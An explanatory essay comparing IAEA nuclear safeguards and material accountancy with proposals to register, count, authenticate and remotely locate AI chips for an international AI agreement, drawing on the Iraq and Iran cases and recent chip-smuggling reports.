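# Where the nuclear Additional Protocol declaration model breaks down for AI

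## What states declare under nuclear safeguards, and what is proposed for AI

Nuclear safeguards are the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses to verify that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Each state first declares to the agency what nuclear material it has, where the material is and what its facilities do with it. Inspectors then check those declarations, largely by measuring the material.

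Several researchers who want international limits on AI use this system as a template. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), call it a "vital role model" for governing the computing power behind AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, lists the IAEA as a common reference point. Under such proposals, states would declare AI chips and data centers somewhat as they now declare uranium and plutonium, and inspectors would check the declarations. How well this would work for AI depends on which level of nuclear declaration is copied. There are two, one from the early 1970s that relies on measurement and one from 1997 that mostly does not.

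### Measured material

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Under these agreements, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material (uranium, thorium and plutonium) in its peaceful activities. Full accounting begins only after mining and ore processing, once the material is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel.

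The state must run its own accounting system that records, by weight, the nuclear material each facility receives, ships, produces, loses or holds. Inspectors make independent measurements and compare them with the books. Paragraph 29 of the model text gives this process, called material accountancy, "fundamental importance", with seals and cameras as supporting measures. The aim is to detect in time if a state diverts a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which it might be able to make one bomb.

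For each defined area, the IAEA states the material unaccounted for as a number with an error margin. This number is the difference between the amount recorded in the books and the amount measured. If a declaration of this kind is wrong, someone with the right instruments can show by how many grams.

### Iraq and the missing entries

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but after the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA teams working with a United Nations commission uncovered an extensive secret weapons program there. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), annual inspections of Iraq's declared facilities had missed it almost entirely. Some of the hidden work took place at locations that already held declared material, but during routine inspections, inspectors had access only to agreed "strategic points" within a facility.

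Safeguards specialists distinguish between correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. Accountancy is good at testing correctness. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) records that in March 1995 the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which member states sit, decided that safeguards should verify both correctness and completeness.

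The IAEA wanted information about places and activities where no nuclear material was present, but the existing agreements gave it no clear right to most of this information. Spain suggested that the Board could interpret the agreements broadly, in light of their purpose, while Egypt wanted them interpreted narrowly. The Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, replied that the agreements were bilateral treaties, which the agency could not reinterpret on its own, and that a state could withdraw any permission it had given voluntarily. A committee of member states therefore negotiated a new legal instrument between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved it in May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540).

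### What the Additional Protocol covers

Article 2 of the Protocol sets out what a state must declare. Articles 4 and 5 set out when inspectors may make short-notice visits, known as complementary access.

| Item or place | When inspectors may visit |
|---|---|
| Every building on a nuclear site, with its use and a map | Selectively, to assure themselves that nothing undeclared is there |
| Uranium mines, larger stocks of unrefined uranium and thorium, exempted material, certain wastes | Selectively, for the same purpose |
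| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material; factories for listed items such as centrifuge parts | Only to resolve a question or an inconsistency |
| Exports of listed equipment; ten-year plans for the nuclear fuel cycle | No visit attaches to the entry itself |
| Other places that the IAEA names | To take environmental samples, if there is a question or an inconsistency |

According to the US Department of Energy's summary of the terms, the agency gives at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours when its inspectors are already on the site. A state can ask for "managed access", which protects commercial secrets as long as inspectors can still do their work. For private research that the government neither funds nor controls, the state must make only "every reasonable effort" to declare it. Negotiators chose this weaker wording because many governments doubted that they could compel private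 firms. It is an awkward precedent for AI, because private companies do most of the leading work.

The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* page describes the instrument as "not a stand-alone agreement". A state can add it only to a safeguards agreement it already has, and doing so is voluntary. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025 also had an Additional Protocol in force.

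Each of the five nuclear-weapon states chooses which of the Additional Protocol's measures it will accept. At the Board's May 1997 meeting, the United States offered to accept the whole Protocol except where national security was directly at stake. China and Russia offered measures connected with the activities of non-nuclear-weapon states, but not complementary access. Most frontier AI development happens in the United States and China, so the Protocol is a poor guide to what those two governments would agree to declare about AI.

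### "Mechanistically or systematically"

Under Article 4, the IAEA "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the information that states supply under Article 2. Inspectors may visit on the terms above, but they have no mandate to check every entry. By contrast, the agency must reach a technical conclusion on every accounting area for nuclear material, usually once a year. The Protocol also does not require states to provide detailed material accountancy for its entries on mines, unrefined uranium and thorium, and some exempted material.

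Rosenthal and colleagues describe the origins of the restriction. Some states, perhaps most, thought the Secretariat had at times applied the older agreements too mechanically, without considering whether a given check was worth making. They also worried about how often inspectors would visit, and whose premises. In 1996 Japan proposed ruling out "systematic or mechanistic" verification and allowing visits only to resolve questions and inconsistencies. Australia, Sweden and others objected that this would defeat the purpose, and the United States warned that an agency without the means to pursue undeclared sites would be "fighting the last war". The final wording was a compromise that owes much to a German draft of January 1997. It gave inspectors selective access to nuclear sites without requiring them to cite a discrepancy first, but did not allow line-by-line checks.

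At the same meetings, the Secretariat noted that the information in Article 2 was largely qualitative, so the agency would not have treated it mechanistically in any case. This matters more for AI than the diplomacy does, because negotiators of an AI treaty could remove the restriction in Article 4 and require inspectors to verify everything, but they could not draft a rule that turns the description of a building or a research program into a quantity an inspector can measure.

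The Additional Protocol can be loose about what states declare because it supplements measured accounts of nuclear material. An inspector can learn much more from a description of a laboratory when there is a verified inventory to compare it with. Australia argued in 1996 that inspectors needed access to confirm that a state's declared nuclear program was consistent with its holdings of nuclear material and its capacity to produce more.

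An AI agreement modeled on the Protocol alone would include lists of data centers, chip factories and research plans, plus a right to visit at short notice. The Protocol's drafters never meant this part of nuclear safeguards to stand alone. Such an agreement might still be worth having, since Iraq showed that accounts alone can miss an entire weapons program. But inspectors would have no accounts to balance and could only compare descriptions with other descriptions.

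### What there is to declare in AI

A current AI model is a computer file containing weights, the numbers the system learned. With a little code, the weights make up a usable AI. Training produces the weights, and inference is running the finished model to get outputs. Both consist of vast numbers of simple arithmetic operations, and AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), carry out many of them in parallel. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers, which provide the power, cooling and networking they need.

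Compute is the amount of this arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at a common level of precision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sixteen H100s, running lower-precision arithmetic at half their theoretical peak, would need about a week to do 10^22 operations and two years to do 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

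Although the worry is about what models can do, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) argues that chips are easier to verify than electricity, data or algorithms. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little physical space that a verifier would have to search almost everywhere for them. Chips are bulkier and more specialized, so a verifier can account for their use with less intrusion. This makes chips the best available candidate for declaration, but it does not show that they are good enough.

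The most straightforward proposal for an AI declaration comes from Krawec (2026), whose *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* looks for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools. One of those tools is the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear facility itemizes all its material by type, quantity, form and location. Krawec's counterpart is a "Hardware Inventory Report" covering everything in a data center: chips, host processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling. The AI developer or the data center operator would have to submit the report confidentially to a central authority. Krawec rates the idea as sound in concept but low in feasibility for now, since no authority exists that could demand such reports.

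The physical inventory listing is part of the first level of safeguards, which is based on measurement. The IAEA uses it in a wider evaluation, comparing the state's figures with inspection data to look for losses. A hardware inventory for AI needs an equivalent evaluation to show whether anything is missing.

Scher and Abecassis's group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, has drafted a complete treaty. It covers any cluster of chips with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or about $500,000 of hardware in 2025. Each state would give a new international body an up-to-date register of these clusters, listing the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnections of the chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onward. Broken chips would stay on the register until the body certified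 their destruction.

The AI draft's declaration rules largely follow nuclear accounting, which tracks inventory, transfers and losses, but some are stricter. Both systems ask for about two weeks' notice before a large transfer. The IAEA may use that time to identify and seal the material but must not delay the shipment, whereas under the AI draft no chip could move until the new body approved the transfer.

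Scher and colleagues ask for more than a register of chips. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a list of serial numbers does not show whether such a run has taken place. States would therefore also report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, including its code, its data and an estimate of the operations it will use. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips to check what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* tries to resolve the mismatch between what is registered and what is banned by having states account for computation itself. Under this approach, called compute accounting, a state shows that declared and permitted activities explain all of its large-scale AI computation.

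Whether any of these declarations could be relied on as heavily as nuclear material accountancy depends on what is being declared. Nuclear material suits an accounting system for reasons that have little to do with the IAEA's skill, and each reason needs to be checked for chips, computation and weights.

1. Is it conserved? Uranium does not multiply in storage or disappear without a cause. Even when a reactor transforms it into other elements, the 1972 text has a bookkeeping entry for the loss.
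2. Is it measurable? The verifier, the party checking the declaration, must be able to arrive at the figure without relying on the operator, the party running the equipment, and must know how large the error could be.
3. Is it scarce? A perfect balance at the declared sites means little if a state can easily get more of the same thing elsewhere.
4. Is it tied to the forbidden use? Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or some rarer fissile substitute. The declared item should be just as hard to do without, and its harmful uses should look different from its harmless ones.
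5. Do few parties hold it? Inspectors can visit only so many places, and a state can collect reliable information from only so many declarants.
6. Can anyone detect it when a state hides it? Work with nuclear material tends to leave traces that environmental samples can pick up, including at places missing from the state's declaration.

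## How nuclear material accountancy tests a declaration

The answers to most of these questions are favorable for uranium and plutonium, though not at every kind of plant. An AI scheme should have to match what nuclear inspectors actually achieve, which at some plants is far from a perfect account of the material.

### Drawing up the account

The IAEA Safeguards Glossary (2022) sets out the procedure, which starts before any material arrives. The state sends the agency a description of the new facility's layout and processes, and of the form and flow of the material it will handle. Inspectors check the building against this description, which the agency also uses to divide the facility into material balance areas. An area qualifies if the operator can determine how much material crosses its boundary in each transfer and, when necessary, how much is inside. A large plant may have several areas.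 If a process step is commercially sensitive, the state can ask for a special area around it, so that the accounting depends on what enters and leaves that step.

Within each area, the agency picks key measurement points, where the material is in a measurable form. These are usually the inputs, outputs and storage places.

The operator keeps a ledger for each area and records every change batch by batch. The ledger lists plutonium in grams, and enriched uranium in both grams of uranium and grams of uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that matters most for weapons. The operator also keeps separate operating records. Inspectors can use a reactor's heat output, for example, to estimate how much plutonium it should have produced, so an operator who falsifies the ledger has to falsify the operating records to match. Inspectors can also compare the sender's and receiver's measurements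 of a shipment. If one plant ships a drum as 100 kg and the next plant measures 95 kg, the 5 kg difference goes into the accounts.

About once a year, the operator stops to establish what is physically present and lists it item by item. Inspectors come at the same time or soon afterwards to count and identify items, weigh them, measure volumes, measure radiation from containers and take samples for laboratory analysis. They also test the operator's instruments, for instance by having the operator measure reference samples that the IAEA supplies.

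The evaluation then uses the material balance equation:

**Material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory**

"Receipts" here includes every other increase, such as plutonium produced in a reactor, and "shipments" includes every other decrease, such as waste. The first three terms give the amount that should be present according to the books.

The operator supplies all four numbers, so a dishonest operator could make the equation balance by overstating shipments or waste. Inspectors take their own measurements to prevent this. An operator who removes material can hide it on paper in two basic ways. The operator can leave the figures alone and hope the agency attributes the gap to measurement error, or falsify the figures, which closes the gap but makes them differ from the inspectors' measurements. The agency therefore checks both whether the equation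 balances and whether the operator's figures match the inspectors'.

Material can also leave the accounts legally. The IAEA can end safeguards on material that is too diluted to use or practically impossible to recover. A state can withdraw material for a permitted military purpose, such as fuel for naval reactors, after making an arrangement with the agency. Normal safeguards do not apply while the material is used for that purpose.

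### How much matters, and how soon

The IAEA uses significant quantities to decide how large a loss its inspectors must be able to detect, because a missing gram of plutonium is an accounting problem but a missing 10 kg could be enough for a bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
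|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from other unirradiated forms; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The significant quantities allow for unavoidable manufacturing losses, so they differ from critical masses, the amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. The conversion times pessimistically assume that the state has already built every necessary workshop, tested its processes on substitute materials and finished the non-nuclear parts of the weapon.

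The agency uses conversion times to help decide how often to check. It can check less often when material needs months of further processing. For highly enriched uranium, its timeliness goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). That is longer than the estimated conversion time for highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, so a fully prepared state could divert such material just after one check and have the metal parts ready before the next.

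### A store and a reprocessing plant

A small store might begin the year with 40 sealed cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. If it receives five more cans and ships three, it should have 42 cans containing 84 kg. If all 42 are there, the material unaccounted for is 80 + 10 − 6 − 84 = 0 kg. If there are only 41, it is 2 kg, and the ledger shows which can is missing. In areas like this, where material stays in separate, identifiable items, the IAEA expects the result to be exactly zero and investigates anything else. The same principle applies at most reactors, where the items are fuel assemblies.

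Counting cans does not show whether the operator has replaced some of the plutonium with a dummy material, so inspectors can also measure a random sample. To obtain 8 kg, the operator would have to empty four cans. If inspectors measure seven of the 42 cans with instruments that always recognize a dummy, they have a 53% chance of picking at least one of the four. Measuring 18 cans raises the chance to 90%. For fresh reactor fuel, the IAEA glossary gives a 50% chance of detecting gross defects as an example of how thorough a check might be.

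A reprocessing plant is much harder. It dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, which moves through the plant as liquid and then powder. Some sticks to the equipment and some goes out with the waste. Every measurement has an error, so the balance almost never comes to exactly zero, and it can even be negative, as if plutonium had appeared from nowhere. What matters is whether the result is larger than measurement error could explain. If the errors in the four terms are independent, their squares add up:

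**σ² = σ²(opening) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing)**

Here σ is the standard error of the material unaccounted for. The IAEA publishes the values of σ it expects at normally operating plants, based on experience up to the 1970s. They are 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium at a reprocessing plant and 25% for waste stores.

Suppose a large reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1 percent. That error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

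If errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, they should raise the alarm when more than about 132 kg appears to be missing. An operator who took 8 kg over the year would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of noticing only if the operator took around 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. An annual balance alone therefore cannot rule out the loss of one or even several bombs' worth of plutonium at such a plant.

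Closing the balance more often helps inspectors detect a loss. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed figures continuously available to the agency, so inspectors can draw up balances much more often than once a year. With monthly balances, the plant in the example would handle about 670 kg per balance. If the error were still 1%, it would be less than 7 kg, and a sudden loss of 8 kg would trigger an alarm about a third of the time. This calculation leaves out the difficulty of measuring plutonium inside working tanks and pipes.

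A patient operator could instead take two-thirds of a kilogram every month. To detect this, inspectors have to add up the monthly results. Random measurement errors partly cancel out, leaving a standard error of about 23 kg over the year. Systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, push every balance in the same direction. If all the error were systematic, the standard error for the year would again be 80 kg.

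### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Measurement is also expensive, and sometimes impossible. Inspectors cannot weigh the fuel inside a running reactor, and some reactors now run for 18 months between refuelings. If the yearly inventory comes due while a reactor is closed, inspectors can rely on a seal that has stayed on the reactor since their last verification and on the operator's list of the fuel loaded. They measure the fuel when the reactor next opens.

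If a seal is intact and genuine, the earlier measurement still holds. Cameras cover doors, hatches and transfer routes to detect movements that bypass the measurement points. At the reprocessing plant above, cameras would not reduce the 80 kg error, but an operator who could hide a theft within that error would still have to get the plutonium out of the building past them.

Inspectors call the result continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what has happened to material since someone last verified it. The record depends on seals and cameras, and the IAEA lists tampering with them among the ways to conceal a diversion, along with obstructing inspectors and borrowing material from another facility to fill a gap during an inspection. If continuity breaks, the old measurement shows only what was there at the time, and inspectors have to establish the inventory again.

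### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA had doubted for years whether Iran's declarations were complete, and on 12 June 2025 its Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several locations. The IAEA still had good figures for the declared stock. According to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran had an estimated 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60% uranium-235. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this more highly enriched material, and the unverified part contained less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity.

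The whole 440.9 kg contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* likewise reports enough material for ten weapons, if Iran enriched it further.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work at once, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The agency wrote to Iran on 30 July that a check of the highly enriched uranium, which has a timeliness goal of one month, was already overdue. Inspectors returned to several undamaged facilities that autumn, but not to the bombed ones, and in November the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the material there. A few days later, Iran ended an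 agreement on inspection procedures that it had signed with the IAEA in Cairo in September.

A second US and Israeli campaign, which began on 28 February 2026, halted verification again. By June the IAEA could provide no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. It had seen regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but such images cannot show how much uranium is inside. As of September, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Iran had given inspectors no access to any nuclear facility during the latest reporting period. Britain, France, Germany and the United States proposed a resolution to report Iran's non-compliance to the United Nations.

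The position had changed little by late November 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for and that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. On 12 June 2025, Iran had also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reported that inspectors had planned their first visit for the following day, when the bombing began. The agency therefore does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

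In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Rauf (2025) points out that the IAEA still has its records from just before the attacks, including a count of tagged uranium cylinders by quantity and enrichment. Inspectors could use these records if they returned. Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the agency, suggests that IAEA specialists help Iran recover and catalog the material and then reconstruct the material balance areas.

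How well this would work depends on the condition of the material. The 60% uranium would fit into 16 or more cylinders, each about a meter long and 12 cm wide. These are easy to move and hide, but if they are intact, inspectors can check them against the list much as they would check stored cans. The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the material survived, according to Dawn. If the bombs scattered some of the uranium through rubble, nobody could recover and measure all of it. If the error were 25%, the value the IAEA expects for waste stores, one standard error on 100 kg of uranium-235 in the debris would equal a significant quantity. Iran could then attribute missing cylinders to the bombing, and inspectors could not prove otherwise.

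### The physical facts behind the method

The old records remain useful because uranium decays slowly. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so almost every atom that inspectors verified in June 2025 still exists, whether in a cylinder, in rubble or in something Iran has since made from it. Further enrichment would concentrate the uranium-235 but not create any. Some other isotopes decay quickly enough to affect the accounts, but at a known rate. Plutonium-241, for example, has a half-life of 14.35 years and loses just under 5% of its mass each year.

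Radioactivity lets inspectors check what is in a container without trusting its label. Different isotopes emit radiation with different energies, so a detector outside a can may distinguish plutonium from a dummy. Such measurements cannot remove the 80 kg of uncertainty at a large reprocessing plant, and they don't help where inspectors cannot go, as when Iran refused them access to its uranium.

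The method also depends on weapon-usable material being hard to make. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. A state that wants either material for a bomb needs an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a way to separate plutonium from its spent fuel. A state may try to make the material in secret, as Iraq did, but it cannot copy a few kilograms from an existing stock. Diverting declared material would save the state most of that work, so it is important for inspectors to establish that the declared material is still there.

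## Counting AI chips as if they were nuclear material

AI chips look well suited to nuclear-style accounting. Each chip is a separate object with a serial number, so a data center is more like a store of sealed plutonium cans than a reprocessing plant, and it should be possible to account for every chip.

### A balance for one data center

The chip version of the material balance equation is:

**Expected count = opening stock + deliveries − transfers − retirements**

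Suppose a large data center uses a single model of chip, and its account for the year looks like this:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 |
| Deliveries | + 40,000 |
| Transfers to other sites | − 5,000 |
| Retirements | − 3,000 |
| Expected count | 132,000 |
| Inspectors' count | 131,200 |
| Missing | 800 |

The 800 missing chips are 0.6% of the expected count. At a reprocessing plant, measurement error alone could explain a gap of that size. But chips are counted individually, so either the records are wrong or the chips are somewhere else. Inspectors can use serial numbers to identify which 800 to ask about.

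Suppose each missing chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and achieves 40% utilization, meaning that its workload gets 40% of that theoretical peak. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the chips would perform:

**800 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 operations**

That is slightly less computation than DeepSeek-V3's training used, and two and a half times the limit on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A gap that an ordinary warehouse might write off as clerical error would therefore be enough for a prohibited training run, though whoever had the chips would still need servers, fast networking and power.

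A dishonest operator would probably falsify the records to hide the gap. The easiest entry to falsify is retirements, because chips do fail. If the operator reports 3,800 retirements instead of the actual 3,000, the expected count falls to 131,200 and no chips appear to be missing. The reported failure rate rises from 2.1% to 2.7% of the chips that passed through the site, which would hardly arouse suspicion.

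The draft treaty requires certified destruction of broken chips, which would make them harder to divert. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests inspecting the places that destroy chips. Operators could instead be required to store retired chips until they are obsolete, when there is less to gain from diverting them.

Transfers are easier to check if both the sender and the recipient are on the register. The 5,000 chips that left this site should be recorded elsewhere as deliveries with the same serial numbers. If they went to a buyer outside the system, inspectors have only the seller's paperwork.

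### Inspecting a data center

Baker describes how inspectors could check such an account, mostly using methods with close nuclear precedents. They would first compare the building with its declared layout to rule out hidden rooms. They would then pick serial numbers at random from the operator's list and ask to see those chips.

Random sampling is efficient when many chips are missing. If 800 of the 132,000 listed chips are gone, a sample of 500 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only a single eight-chip server is gone, the chance is 3%. Inspectors would therefore catch a large diversion from one site fairly easily, but could miss small diversions from many sites. This matters because the draft treaty does not require registration of clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. The 800 chips could be split into 50 such clusters, although they would be harder to use together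 for one training run than if they were in a single cluster.

An operator might say that a chip the inspectors asked for had been shipped the day before. To address this, Baker proposes a minimum holding period, during which a site could not ship newly received chips.

Inspectors would also have to look for chips not on the list. A declared data center is a convenient place to hide extra chips because it already has power and cooling. Baker would have inspectors count the chips in server rooms, search rooms that supposedly contain none, and watch the exits so staff could not move chips between rooms ahead of them. Cameras would cover the periods between visits.

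None of this needs new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. The cost is harder to judge. Baker roughly estimated in 2023 that it would be at or below what states already accept for nuclear inspections, as long as the rules cover only large-scale AI development in data centers, but the industry has grown enormously since then.

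### Checking that a chip is genuine

Inspectors cannot identify a chip by its radiation, as they can plutonium. In a working server, a heat sink covers the chip, and the label on the module does not prove which chip is underneath. An operator could replace 800 new chips with 800 older ones carrying copied labels, and the count would stay the same.

The best substitute is cryptographic. A manufacturer can build a secret number, called a private key, into each chip. The inspector sends the chip a random message, and the chip returns a signature that only a holder of the key could produce. But Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can imitate the chip from another device.

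The inspector must also trust the manufacturer's list of genuine keys. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country's inspectors would rely on records from the other country's companies. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because uranium-235 emits the same radiation whoever owns it.

A speed test would help, since an old chip cannot match the speed of a new one. Inspectors would first have to disconnect the server from the network so that a faster machine elsewhere could not do the work. They could also take a few chips to examine in a laboratory, much as nuclear inspectors take samples. Both methods would interrupt the operator's business and would probably be practical only for a small sample of chips.

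### Following chips from the factory

In one important respect, chips are easier to count than uranium. Baker notes that uranium sources, processing equipment and nuclear facilities are fairly widely spread, while production of high-end chips is highly concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, AMD and Google design. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML for the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore register most new AI chips before anyone had a chance to divert them.

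At those plants, Baker would put instruments on the production machines or their power supplies to estimate output. Inspectors would monitor purchases of materials, check the building for undeclared machines, and watch the gates continuously for shipments that did not match the plant's records.

But chips are harder to count inside the plant than in a data center. A plant makes them on silicon wafers, and one wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. Some don't work, and the manufacturer knows the proportion far better than any outsider. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 wafers, or 600,000 potential chips, and 65% work. If it reports 60%, it has 30,000 undeclared working chips. This is closer to the problem at a reprocessing plant, where inspectors have to decide whether a loss is real.

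Unlike dissolved plutonium, a rejected chip is a discrete item that can be counted. Inspectors could require a chip plant to keep its rejects so they can test a sample and watch the rest being destroyed. Inspectors could also compare the plant's declared output with purchases of the specialized memory that each finished AI chip needs.

China's own production complicates this. Huawei designs AI chips that another Chinese company, SMIC, manufactures. Their output is much smaller than Nvidia's, but none of it passes through TSMC, so China would have to open its own plants to inspectors.

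US export controls have mixed effects on AI chip inspections. Scher and Thiergart point out that keeping the chips concentrated in a few countries reduces the number of governments that must agree to inspections. But the controls also give China a reason to build more chip plants of its own, and inspectors would have to cover all of them.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, aims to slow that construction. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), it would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied countries 150 days to align their own rules. If it worked, it would also limit the number of plants a future inspectorate had to watch.

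### Chips sold before any register

Factory monitoring does not cover chips already in use, and no authority keeps a worldwide count. Sales suggest there were more than ten million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and companies have installed many more since.

This makes the opening stock the weakest term in a national or global balance. If a first census of ten million H100-equivalents missed 1% of them, 100,000 would be outside the system from the start, and every later balance could close without revealing them. On the same assumptions as before, the missing chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, roughly a hundred times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.

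Scher and colleagues would search for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, electricity data, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Sales records are a sensible place to start because the manufacturer knows how many chips it made and who first bought them, but it is often much less clear what happened to the chips after that.

Smuggling cases show how quickly chips can become hard to trace. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, so that sum would buy about 80,000 of them. That is a hundred times the gap in the worked example, though the charges are unproven and the count would be lower for newer, more expensive chips.

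Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips ended up in China, but said Nvidia did not know, as Gioino reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). In 2024, the US Commerce Department began examining whether one customer, the Singapore data-center company Megaspeed, had routed Nvidia chips to China, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The case later moved to the Justice Department, and no charges were public as of 1 December 2026.

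If Nvidia really did not know about the smuggling, its books could have balanced throughout. A chip sold lawfully in Singapore and then smuggled to China is missing from the buyer's account rather than the manufacturer's, and no inspector has the right to check the buyer's account as the IAEA would check a nuclear plant's. To encourage insiders to come forward, the US Senate passed a bill in May 2026 to create a reward program for people who report illegal chip exports, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

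### Locating chips remotely

Since inspectors cannot be everywhere, several proposals would use signals from the chips to estimate where they are. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after one millisecond, the round trip was at most about 200 km, so the chip is no more than about 100 km away.

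Slow equipment or a roundabout cable route can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there to a landmark in Singapore would take at least 20 milliseconds. To make the chip appear to be in Singapore, a smuggler would have to extract its key and leave a device there that could answer in the chip's place.

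This technique works on existing hardware. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia H100s. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, counts it among the methods the United States could introduce within about a year, at relatively low cost. The technique gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be running to reply. Avellar suggests using it as a first check, followed by a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, including with AI-generated footage.

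Nvidia already has a product of this kind, free software called Fleet Intelligence, which uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use it, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), a small fraction of the chips Nvidia has sold.

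Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that such methods can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best.

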